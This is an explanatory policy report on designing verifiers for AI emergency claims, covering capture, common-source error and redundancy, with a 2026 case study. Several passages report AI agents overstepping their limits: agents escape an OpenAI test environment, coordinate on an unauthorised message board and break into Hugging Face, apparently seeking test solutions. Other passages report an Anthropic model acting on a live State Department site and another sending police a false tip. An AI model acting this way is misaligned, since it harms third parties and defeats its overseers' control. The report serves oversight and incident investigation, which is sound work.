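# Several independent verifiers or one authoritative body for AI emergency claims

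## AI emergency claims and the bodies that could check them

An AI emergency claim is a public assertion that an AI system has caused, or is about to cause, harm grave enough to justify exceptional measures. The measures might be an order to switch off a widely used model, a ban on publishing research, the seizure of a data centre or, in the extreme case, a military strike. Governments and companies both make such claims. Before anyone acts on a claim, somebody has to find out whether it is true. A verifier is a body that examines the evidence for a claim and reports a finding. A country can give this job to one official verifier, whose finding settles the matter, or let several verifiers check separately.

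AI emergency claims can differ in kind and in the evidence needed to check them. A developer may announce that one of its models has escaped its control and is running on computers elsewhere. To check this, a verifier would need the developer's logs. A government may blame an AI system for a cyberattack on a hospital network, in which case the verifier would also need the hospital's logs. Or a minister may play a recording in which engineers seem to warn that a model is about to shut down the power grid, and ask parliament for emergency powers the same evening. The verifier would then have to find out where the recording came from, since an AI system could have made it.

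### Two ways to be wrong

A false claim of an AI emergency is dangerous because of the powers it can unlock, and legislators in Washington are already drafting some of those powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order major AI companies to shut down, suspend or slow advanced models. The order would cover models that the federal government itself determines to be an unacceptable risk to public safety or national security (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action*, 2026). The department would consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Both officials serve the same president as the Homeland Security secretary, so their agreement would be weak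 protection against a president who wanted a pretext for such an order.

The draft SAFE AI Act, which members of both parties back, has a related timing problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). During that period, the Secretary could have the power to halt a model without much of the testing regime that ought to inform its use.

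Finding that no emergency exists when one does (a false denial) can be as serious as finding that one exists when it does not (a false confirmation). If an agent is copying itself across rented servers, each day that officials doubt the claim lets it spread to more servers and makes the clean-up harder. With the same evidence, a verifier can usually reduce one of these errors only by accepting more of the other. If it demands stronger proof before confirming an emergency, it will miss more real ones. A verifier may also find that the evidence does not settle the matter. This is likely to be common in an emergency, so somebody has to decide in advance whether such a finding permits the exceptional measures or blocks them.

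### What a verifier has to establish

To check an AI emergency claim, a body has to establish whether the event happened, whether an AI system did it, whether a person told the system to do it, and whether the danger is still growing. Some parts of a claim can be true while others are false, as an episode from 2026 shows. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. A claim that an AI had hacked the State Department would have been false, although an AI had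 left its test and acted on a live government website without being told to.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is a set of ten voluntary practices from the US federal standards institute (NIST) and two US security agencies (NSA and CISA). It defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an agent obeys a command that an attacker hid in a web page (a prompt injection), the guidance does not treat that action as the primary cause of a control incident, even though the damage may be identical. A verifier therefore has to establish both what the agent did and where the instruction came from, which is often the harder part.

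Verification is also complicated by differences in how laws define a serious AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several definitions. Under California's SB 53, a model's loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a separate clause covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The EU's AI Act ties its "serious incident" mainly to harm that has already happened. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but Californian officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026). Two honest verifiers with the same logs could therefore publish opposite verdicts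 without either making a mistake, simply because each applied its own statute.

The developer of an AI agent, or the company that runs it, normally holds the evidence needed to check an emergency claim, and can decide what everybody else sees unless a law provides otherwise. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists three kinds of evidence that an investigator needs: activity logs, documentation of the system together with access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The logs are most useful when they include the agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while it works. Public incident databases usually lack such material because they rely on voluntary reports and published sources.

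### The candidates

The great advantage of an official investigator is that a statute can let it demand records and protect the secrets in them. The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes an independent federal agency that Congress charges with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country. The board is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, and can criticise the FAA in public. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, reported that the board made 33 recommendations to the FAA after a mid-air collision killed 67 people near Washington in January 2025, and called the FAA's responses to 11 of them unacceptable. But the board could not make the FAA comply, and the FAA had still not agreed to mandate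 a warning system that the board wanted in aircraft.

The weak point of an official body is capture, in which a party with a stake in its finding controls or influences it through appointments, money, access or threats. Even a respected board depends on politicians to fill its seats. In August 2026 the NTSB's vice chairman announced his retirement, which would leave the five-member board with three members unless a new one arrived by early October (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*). Whoever fills several vacancies at once can change what a small board is likely to find, though a vacancy is not itself capture. Any one government would find it harder to control appointments to an international body, but such a body would generally need a state's consent to enter its territory and see its records.

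Other states' AI institutes are a second possibility. These government bodies test advanced AI models, and they include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI signed the October guidance as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The institutes have specialist staff, but they cannot compel a developer in another country to cooperate, and they answer to governments that may be the claimant's allies or rivals.

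Academic labs can analyse malicious code, test a recording for signs of forgery or try to reproduce a model's behaviour, all without the claimant's permission. They rarely see private logs, and they depend on grants and model access, which funders and developers can withdraw.

Developers have the best evidence about their own systems and the engineers who understand it, but they also have the most to lose. Hoefer notes that a candid incident report may be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a recurrence. A developer that holds the logs also may not read them in time. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this only in late September and that the police heard of it in early October.

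Civil-society investigators, such as journalists, campaign groups and people who run incident databases, can publish information that officials and companies would prefer to keep quiet. However, their evidence is patchy. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) judges two of the main incident databases too limited in scope and reliability for government use, and better suited to public accountability.

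| Verifier | Access to evidence | Skill | Legal power | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official body | Can demand records if its statute allows | Depends on hiring | Strong at home | Answers to those who appoint and fund it |
| Other states' AI institutes | By agreement or invitation | High in model testing | None abroad | Its own government's interests |
| Academic labs | Public models, code samples, recordings | Deep but narrow | None | Reputation, grants, continued model access |
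| Developers | Nearly complete for their own systems | Highest on their own systems | Control their own records only | Liability, share price, rivalry |
| Civil-society investigators | Witnesses, leaks, public traces | Uneven | None | Mission, donors, attention |

No row of the table is strong in every column, and the gaps are larger than the table suggests. Sidhu and colleagues observe that signs of an incident may be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and downstream developers, so that no single actor sees them all. Checking a claim is harder still when a state runs the AI system. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, assessed twenty technical mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI systems in use, and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that operates the system and does not cooperate. To check a claim about a government's own AI, outsiders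 would have to rely heavily on witnesses, leaks and whatever the government chose to show them.

### Three designs

A single authority would collect the evidence and issue the only official finding. Several verifiers would instead investigate separately and each publish a finding, so this design needs a decision rule for combining the findings into one outcome. The rule could require unanimity, a majority, or just one confirmation. Without a rule, an official who wants to use emergency powers can pick whichever finding supports using them.

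Air-crash investigation uses a design between a single authoritative body and several independent verifiers. One state's agency is legally in charge, and other states with a connection to the crash send accredited representatives, who have a right to take part and to comment on the draft report. This is routine for the NTSB, which reported in a budget request to Congress that it was taking part in over 200 foreign aviation investigations as accredited representative, alongside more than 1,000 domestic transport investigations. An AI version might put a national investigator in charge and give seats to a foreign institute, a university lab and the company whose systems the AI agent attacked.

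Proposals for an AI investigator have mostly been modelled on the transport boards. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase (2024) called for an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend remedies. They would combine this single investigator with compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports, and reports from journalists and the public. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and hazardous life-science research, and argues for an incident regime with legal force. GovAI's brief recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, along with rules on which data developers must preserve. It notes that the EU's reporting regime requires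 no outside investigation. In November 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

The newest bills in Congress differ on who should do the testing. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would embed government evaluators inside AI companies, while two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would rely on independent verification organisations. Much of the practical detail is undecided, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

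The analogy with air crashes is seriously limited because a crash board investigates an event that is over and can take a year or more, while a verifier of an emergency claim may have only a day. In its case for incident reporting, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, puts a coordinated response first where speed is critical and an investigation of root causes afterwards. That order is sensible for containing damage, but it means the most drastic decisions are made when the least checking has been done. An AI investigator modelled on transport accident boards would need to produce a fast preliminary finding, with its uncertainty stated, as well as a slow final one.

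### The case for one body and the case for several

Speed is the best argument for a single body. It can keep trained staff on call and arrange access to a developer's logs in advance, whereas five verifiers might spend the first day negotiating access. One body can also protect secrets more easily. The records of a serious incident may contain unpatched security holes or intelligence sources, and each extra copy makes a leak more likely. Responsibility is also clearer, because parliament and the courts know whom to question if the body gets it wrong. Finally, a government cannot pick the verdict it prefers if only one body issues them.

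Supporters of several verifiers reply that the last advantage disappears if the government controls the one body, because it can then get the verdict it wants without shopping for one. Capturing or silencing five verifiers in different countries, with different funders, is much harder than replacing the head of one agency. Separate teams can also catch one another's mistakes, except where they rely on the same faulty evidence. A foreign government or an opposition party that would dismiss an official finding may accept it once a body it has no reason to suspect reaches the same conclusion.

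A single body with full access may well offer more protection than five verifiers who all read the same log file, selected by the developer. The lead-investigator design is meant to keep control in one place while letting outsiders see the original records. It works only if outsiders can see those records early and publish a dissent without the lead investigator's permission.

### Five questions for comparing cases

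Older inquiries can help to decide between these designs, provided that one looks for the same facts in each.

- Who held the evidence? This includes physical possession of the original records and the legal right to refuse access to them.
- Who chose the verifier? A sponsor can invite a body because it expects a welcome finding, and the choice may settle the result before work begins.
- How long did it take? A correct finding that arrives after the emergency powers have done their work protects nobody from them.
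- Did the findings conflict? If they did, the cause may have been different evidence, different definitions, error or pressure.
- Who used the conflict? A government eager to act can cite the one confirmation, and a developer eager to carry on can cite the one denial. Sometimes, on the other hand, a disagreement forces the release of records that a single authority would have kept closed.

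## When a second verifier reduces error, and when it does not

The mathematical case for using several verifiers goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out his jury theorem. The theorem, set out in modern form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), covers a group that votes between two answers, one of them correct. It assumes that all members have the same chance of being right, that this chance is better than one half, and that their errors are independent, so learning that one member is wrong does not make it more likely that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right than the majority of a smaller one (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

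If three independent verifiers are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.384. A majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% for a single verifier. With five verifiers, the figure rises to 94.2%, and with seven, to 96.7%. But adding verifiers increases error if each is right only 40% of the time. The majority is then right 35% of the time with three verifiers and 32% with five.

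A verifier can also average 80% accuracy and still be useless. If four claims in five are false, a body that denies every claim will be right 80% of the time but miss every real emergency, and adding two more bodies like it won't help. The encyclopedia describes a stricter version of the theorem, in which each judge must do better than a coin toss both when the defendant is guilty and when he is innocent. A verifier of emergency claims must likewise do better than a coin toss both when a claim is true and when it is false.

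### Shared evidence

Independence is the harder condition to meet. According to the encyclopedia, two labs that never communicate can still make the same mistake because they read the same doctored log or use the same faulty method. This is a common-source error, and whole intelligence services have made it by relying on one informant.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared evidence misleads all three verifiers at once. If each verifier is still right 80% of the time overall, it must be right 88.9% of the time when the evidence is sound, since 0.9 × 0.889 = 0.8. A majority of three is then right 96.6% of the time when the evidence is sound. But the evidence is sound only 90% of the time, so the majority is right 0.9 × 0.966, or about 87%, of the time overall. Five verifiers raise this to 89%, and no number of verifiers can raise it above 90%. The same limit applies to backup systems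 in engineering. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, states as a general rule that redundancy cannot reduce the risk of failure below the risk of a failure that hits every copy at once.

A unanimous verdict is also weaker evidence than it looks. If their errors are fully independent, three verifiers who agree are right 98.5% of the time, but this falls to 86% once the 10% chance of misleading evidence is included. In the same model, a two-to-one majority is right slightly more often, 89% of the time, because the verifiers can only split when the evidence has not misled them all. Real evidence rarely misleads either every verifier or none, but an official should still find out what the three had in common before treating their agreement as proof.

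Theorists have tried to preserve Condorcet's result by applying it separately to each set of circumstances, such as all cases with the same witnesses and laboratory tests. Within each set, the jurors' remaining errors may well be independent. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some sets include a witness who seems honest but is lying. In those cases most jurors are wrong more often than right, so a bigger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that shared evidence breaks the independence assumption in many expert panels and arguably every courtroom case.

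When a second verifier checks an AI emergency claim, its source of evidence matters more than its skill. If it has only the developer logs that the first team used, it can catch the first team's misreading of them, but it needs another source, such as the victim's server records, to catch a false entry in the logs.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Computer scientists have tested whether people working separately make independent errors. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method depends on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

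Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification, which originally came from an aerospace company. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Twenty-seven programs passed, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million more cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

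Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent errors at the same individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such cases. On two occasions, eight programs failed at once.

The students had not copied from one another, and programs from different universities shared faults. One Irvine program failed on 97 of the million cases, and a particular Virginia program also failed on 94 of those. A capable person could easily make some of these mistakes alone. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, looked for an angle of zero and forgot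 about 180 degrees. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with other programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people working separately will make mistakes on the same parts.

Knight and Leveson had tested only one fairly small program. They concluded that the gain from multiple versions may be smaller than the theory of independent errors predicts, but not that multiple versions are useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption for systems that must almost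 never fail.

Interest in the subject has revived because language models have made programs so easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to generate many versions of a program from one specification. Verifiers are likely to use language models too, for instance to search millions of lines of an agent's logs. If three institutes use the same model for this, they may well all miss the same line.

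### Capture under different decision rules

Verifiers may be wrong because of outside pressure as well as honest error. Suppose a government makes a false claim, and each verifier independently has a 0.2 chance of being under its influence. Verifiers under its influence confirm the claim, and the others reject it. With a single official body, the false claim passes with probability 0.2. With three bodies, the probability depends almost entirely on the decision rule.

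If all three bodies must confirm the claim, the government must have captured all three, which has probability 0.2³, or 0.008. Under a majority rule, it must have captured at least two, which has probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.008, or 0.104. If one confirmation is enough, the claim passes unless all three bodies are free, so it passes with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488, more than twice the 0.2 for a single body.

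In the reverse case, the emergency is real and somebody, perhaps the developer of the AI system, wants it denied. Captured verifiers deny it and the others confirm it. Requiring unanimity is then the most dangerous rule, because one captured verifier can block the response.

| Rule for confirming a claim | Chance that a false claim passes | Chance that a true emergency is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 0.2 | 0.2 |
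| Three bodies, all must confirm | 0.008 | 0.488 |
| Three bodies, majority | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Three bodies, any one is enough | 0.488 | 0.008 |

Majority voting makes both false confirmations and false denials less likely than relying on the single body does. Compared with majority voting, requiring unanimity or acting on any one confirmation reduces one error but increases the other. Moving from a majority rule to unanimity lowers the chance of a false confirmation by 0.096 and raises the chance of a false denial by 0.384, four times as much. Unanimity is therefore better only if the harm of a false confirmation, multiplied by the frequency of false claims, is more than four times the harm of a false denial multiplied by the frequency of real emergencies. Acting on any one confirmation is better than majority voting only if the second product is more than four times the first.

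A country can require more confirmations for measures that would do more damage if the claim turned out to be false. Pausing a single model for two days would do limited damage, so a law might allow it on one confirmation. Seizing data centres or censoring research would do far more, so the law could require all three confirmations.

Adding verifiers makes a false claim more likely to pass if any one confirmation is enough. With five verifiers, the chance rises from 0.488 to 0.672. It may be higher in practice, because a government can create or invite a friendly verifier, as some governments do with election observers. A law that lists the verifiers before any emergency begins would prevent this.

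The figures also hold only if each body's capture is independent of the others. If one ministry appoints and pays all three bodies, it may control all of them or none. In that case every rule in the table gives 0.2, and the two extra institutions the country pays for add no protection.

### When people know they have a backup

People may put in less effort when they know others are doing the same job, a problem that spare engines don't have. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned against the rush to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. He described three ways extra protection can backfire.

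Sagan's first worry is that an added part can bring down all the others. In an example that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints, he assumes that 40% of engine failures on an airliner, such as fires and explosions, also destroy the remaining engines. If failures are rare and the aircraft can fly on any one engine, adding a second engine cuts the risk of losing all power by about a fifth. Adding a third raises the risk to about a fifth more than with a single engine. Boeing used this type of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines. An infiltrator poses the same problem among guards, as might a careless institute among verifiers if it leaks an unpatched security hole. The other institutes cannot undo the leak, however careful they are.

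A second verifier can also lead to shirking, because people put in less effort when they believe somebody else will do the job. Don Norman, a design researcher, endorsed Sagan's argument in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), and noted that the more people check a system, the less thorough each of them tends to be.

Overconfidence is the last of the three, and Sagan's main example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, worried that cold weather would stiffen a rubber seal called an O-ring. Four senior managers at the company first supported a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of a second O-ring behind the first. The cold then disabled both. The official inquiry instead stressed the pressure to launch on time, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed procedures through which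 engineers had gradually learned to accept abnormal risks. If Sagan is right, a minister who knows that five bodies will check a claim may be quicker to make it.

How much this matters depends on numbers that nobody has. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) showed how much of Sagan's result comes from one assumption about shirking. Sagan's model starts with one guard who is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards and useless with six. Bunn changed the subtraction to a multiplication, so that each extra guard lowers every guard's remaining effectiveness by 15%. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly as more are added. If each extra guard lowers the remaining effectiveness by only 5%, the force soon reaches nearly 100% and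 stays there.

Bunn also pointed out that having more guards can help against infiltrators. A larger force can require two people to be present at a critical point at all times, and one traitor among twenty guards does much less harm than one among five. He proposed to settle the argument with data from mock attacks on nuclear sites. Governments could do something similar for AI by giving their verifiers staged incidents, some real and some fake, and counting the mistakes.

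In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. Only infiltration made security fall as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration worse. Overconfidence did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the system vulnerable to infiltration. Security fell largely because the simulated managers kept hiring guards while their capacity to supervise them stayed fixed. This suggests that a government should not add verifiers faster than it can vet them.

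Shirking is probably a smaller danger for verifiers than for guards if each body publishes its finding under its own name, because an institute that misses a forgery two others catch will look foolish. If the bodies sign a joint statement, nobody outside can tell who did the work. Asking each one to file its finding before it sees the others' would also stop the slower teams from copying the fastest.

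### Landau's defence of duplication

Martin Landau, another political scientist, had argued for redundancy in government in 1969, in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He began with a flight on which the rudder had a problem, but the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau thought that reformers who wanted to remove every overlap from public administration would leave it without such backups.

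His most useful point here is that in an organisation with only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected". Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) applies this passage to American weapons programmes. A second verifier can help reveal errors, even though two verifiers cannot form a majority when they disagree. A single verifier who is right 80% of the time is wrong 20% of the time, with nothing to mark those verdicts as wrong. Two independent, equally accurate verifiers are both wrong only 4% of the time. They disagree 32% of the time, and each disagreement is a reason to check the claim again.

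Somebody then has to decide what to do while the second verifier checks the claim. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs control the signals around Gothenburg. If the programs disagree, the lights turn red and the trains stop. AI emergencies have no equivalent safe default. Shutting down every suspect model is itself the exceptional measure the verifiers were supposed to check, and doing nothing may give a real runaway agent another day to spread.

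Landau also held that reliability is cheap. A passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives his argument that arithmetic increases in redundancy bring geometric increases in reliability. If each verifier has a 0.2 chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail drops from 0.2 with one verifier to 0.04 with two and 0.008 with three, while the cost rises in equal steps. But this calculation requires verifiers to fail independently, as Condorcet's theorem does, and the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students did not meet that condition.

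Landau's argument, like the engineers', treats the parts of a system as if they had no aims of their own. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticized earlier work on redundancy for this and built a model in which agencies choose how hard to work and may have different goals from the politicians who oversee them. A government that sets up three verifiers will be dealing with agencies like these.

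### Splitting the evidence between regulators

Economists have a different argument for having more than one body, one that does not assume the bodies are honest. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) model regulators who would take a bribe. A regulator who discovers something a company wants to hide can offer to keep quiet for a price. To prevent this, the government must reward honest reporting with at least as much as the regulator could get from the company.

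Suppose a company has two damaging secrets, and hiding the first is worth 10 million dollars if the second also stays hidden but only 2 million if the second comes out. A regulator who sees both secrets knows what silence is worth to the company and can ask for the full amount. If each secret instead goes to a different regulator, the one who sees the first doesn't know whether the other has found the second or will report it. To be sure the company accepts, this regulator can ask for no more than 2 million. A reward slightly above 2 million is then enough to keep the regulator honest, whereas the government might have had to pay 10 million if one regulator saw both secrets.

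The result rests on several assumptions. One, which Laffont and Martimort state themselves, is that the regulators make only "safe" offers, which the company will accept whatever it privately knows. A bolder regulator might demand 10 million and risk a refusal. The regulators must also not conspire, since two who pool what they know are in the same position as one. Finally, the government that designs the rewards must want the truth. That is a reasonable assumption when the danger is a company that wants to hide an accident, but it fails when the government is making a false emergency claim, because that same government sets the rewards.

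The model also favours having each body watch something different. For an AI incident, one might examine the developer's records while another examined the cloud provider's. The developer could not then suppress all the evidence by capturing only one of them. Separate sources of evidence also reduce common-source error, so this design helps against both capture and honest mistakes. The drawback is that neither body sees the whole incident, so someone has to combine their findings quickly.

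### Rival parties with something to hide

Sometimes no neutral verifier is available and an official has to rely on people with a stake in the answer. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) analyzes when this can succeed. In its model, an interested party can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

Suppose a developer knows how serious an incident is, on a scale from 0 to 10, and wants the government to think it minor. If the true figure is 0, the developer will release its logs, since nothing could make the incident look less serious. Knowing this, the official concludes that a developer who stays silent has an incident of at least 1. A developer at 1 would then rather release its logs than be grouped with the worse cases. The same reasoning applies at 2, 3 and so on, until only a developer at 10 has nothing to gain by releasing its logs. A sceptical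 official can therefore learn the truth from a single informant by assuming the worst about anything the informant leaves out.

This official has to know which conclusion would benefit the developer and that the developer has the logs. If the developer might have lost them by accident, its silence is much weaker evidence. Legal duties to preserve records are therefore valuable even before anyone asks to read them.

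A naive official, who takes whatever evidence arrives at face value, needs to hear from parties with opposing interests. If the government's security service wants the incident to look serious and the developer wants it to look minor, each will release evidence that the other would rather withhold. Milgrom and Roberts show that this competition can lead even a naive official to the right decision. The result requires that, for every mistaken decision the official might make, at least one party prefers the correct decision and can prove the case for it.

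Competitors can fail to meet that condition. Two AI companies may compete for customers and still both want an incident to look minor because they fear regulation. A security service that wants new powers and a developer that wants its competitors shut down may both want an incident treated as an emergency. In either case, the official could hear from two supposed opponents and still not see the evidence that mattered.

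This mechanism fails when the official cannot check the evidence. If a party can forge a log as easily as it can produce a real one, the official can infer nothing from whether the party releases or withholds it. Whatever happened, the developer will call the incident minor and the security service will call it serious, and a third interested party will only add another assertion. The official would learn more from a copy of the logs that the developer had been required to deposit elsewhere before the dispute began, because comparing the two copies would reveal any later change to the developer's own.

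## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their test environment, worked together without permission and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Nobody had told them to attack the company. Hugging Face noticed and announced the intrusion before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI and Hugging Face, and then a small team of outside researchers, investigated the same few days. Readers can compare their accounts to see what a second and third verifier add when one company owns most of the evidence.

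### From the first disclosure to the August reports

Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company had logged more than 17,000 actions by what it took to be an autonomous system of AI agents, but did not know which model was behind them. It had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. When its staff gave the attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis, safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, a problem other verifiers should expect. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers.

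OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later an internal alert led OpenAI's security team to agents misbehaving inside the company's own network. According to the technical report OpenAI later published, on 20 July the team found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials while dealing with its own break-in, and had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The two companies had found the same traces in separate records, which is about the best evidence of responsibility a verifier could hope for.

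The next day OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models had carried out the attack. It said the models had been trying to pass the test and had gone to Hugging Face's database for the solutions. It also said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI's account left out Hugging Face's part in connecting the alert to the break-in.

Pressure for a fuller account grew quickly. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the company was still investigating, and OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the agents had got into four accounts on four other services.

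Hugging Face had by then published a detailed post-mortem, with contributions from OpenAI. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduced its main findings. Hugging Face had used server logs to reconstruct about 17,600 of the actions the intruder took between 9 and 13 July. Some of the logs were its own, and others came from an outside computer that the agents had used as a base. Its staff had copied the outside computer's logs while fighting off the intrusion.

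On 5 August OpenAI staff gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the events by date, based on the video of the talk. The speakers traced the trouble to May, two months before the attack, and confirmed that OpenAI had learned from Hugging Face's reply that it was responsible.

OpenAI's technical report then came out on 26 August, together with *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had let the three read the agents' own records on its premises, and their report set out what they had learned.

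### Three ways to count an attack

The accounts of the attack's size differ mainly because each party counted what it could see. Hugging Face counted the intruder's actions and found that the only customer content reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with the test. OpenAI reported that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues counted agents and found that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had never authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

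These figures are compatible, but the last one implies a different kind of event. The post-mortem mostly refers to "the agent", and a single program running continuously could have taken all 17,600 actions. Hundreds of agents that share discoveries and divide up the work are harder to stop, because the rest can carry on when one is shut down. Hugging Face had seen signs of a swarm from the start, but it could not tell how many agents were involved or how they communicated.

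Wijk and colleagues also found from OpenAI's records that many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face locked out the rest. OpenAI had credited Hugging Face in July with detecting and stopping the attack. The agents that stopped on 12 July included all eleven that the researchers identified as the main coordinators, and the researchers do not know why so many stopped at once. A verifier who had to say that weekend whether the danger was still growing would have needed to know that these agents had stopped. Hugging Face did not have this information, and OpenAI had it but did not know that an attack was under way.

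| Party | Records it used | What it alone could establish | What it had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its server logs, and agents' logs copied from an outside computer | What the intruders reached on its systems | Which models they were, and why they came |
| OpenAI | Agents' transcripts, the message board, internal security alerts | Whose agents they were, and what its staff had noticed earlier | How much damage Hugging Face had suffered |
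| METR and Redwood | Copies of about 1,300 transcripts and of the message board, all from OpenAI | Nothing from records of their own | That OpenAI had removed nothing from the transcripts |

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The clearest disagreement is about motive. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. An automated scorer then marks the attempt. Some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

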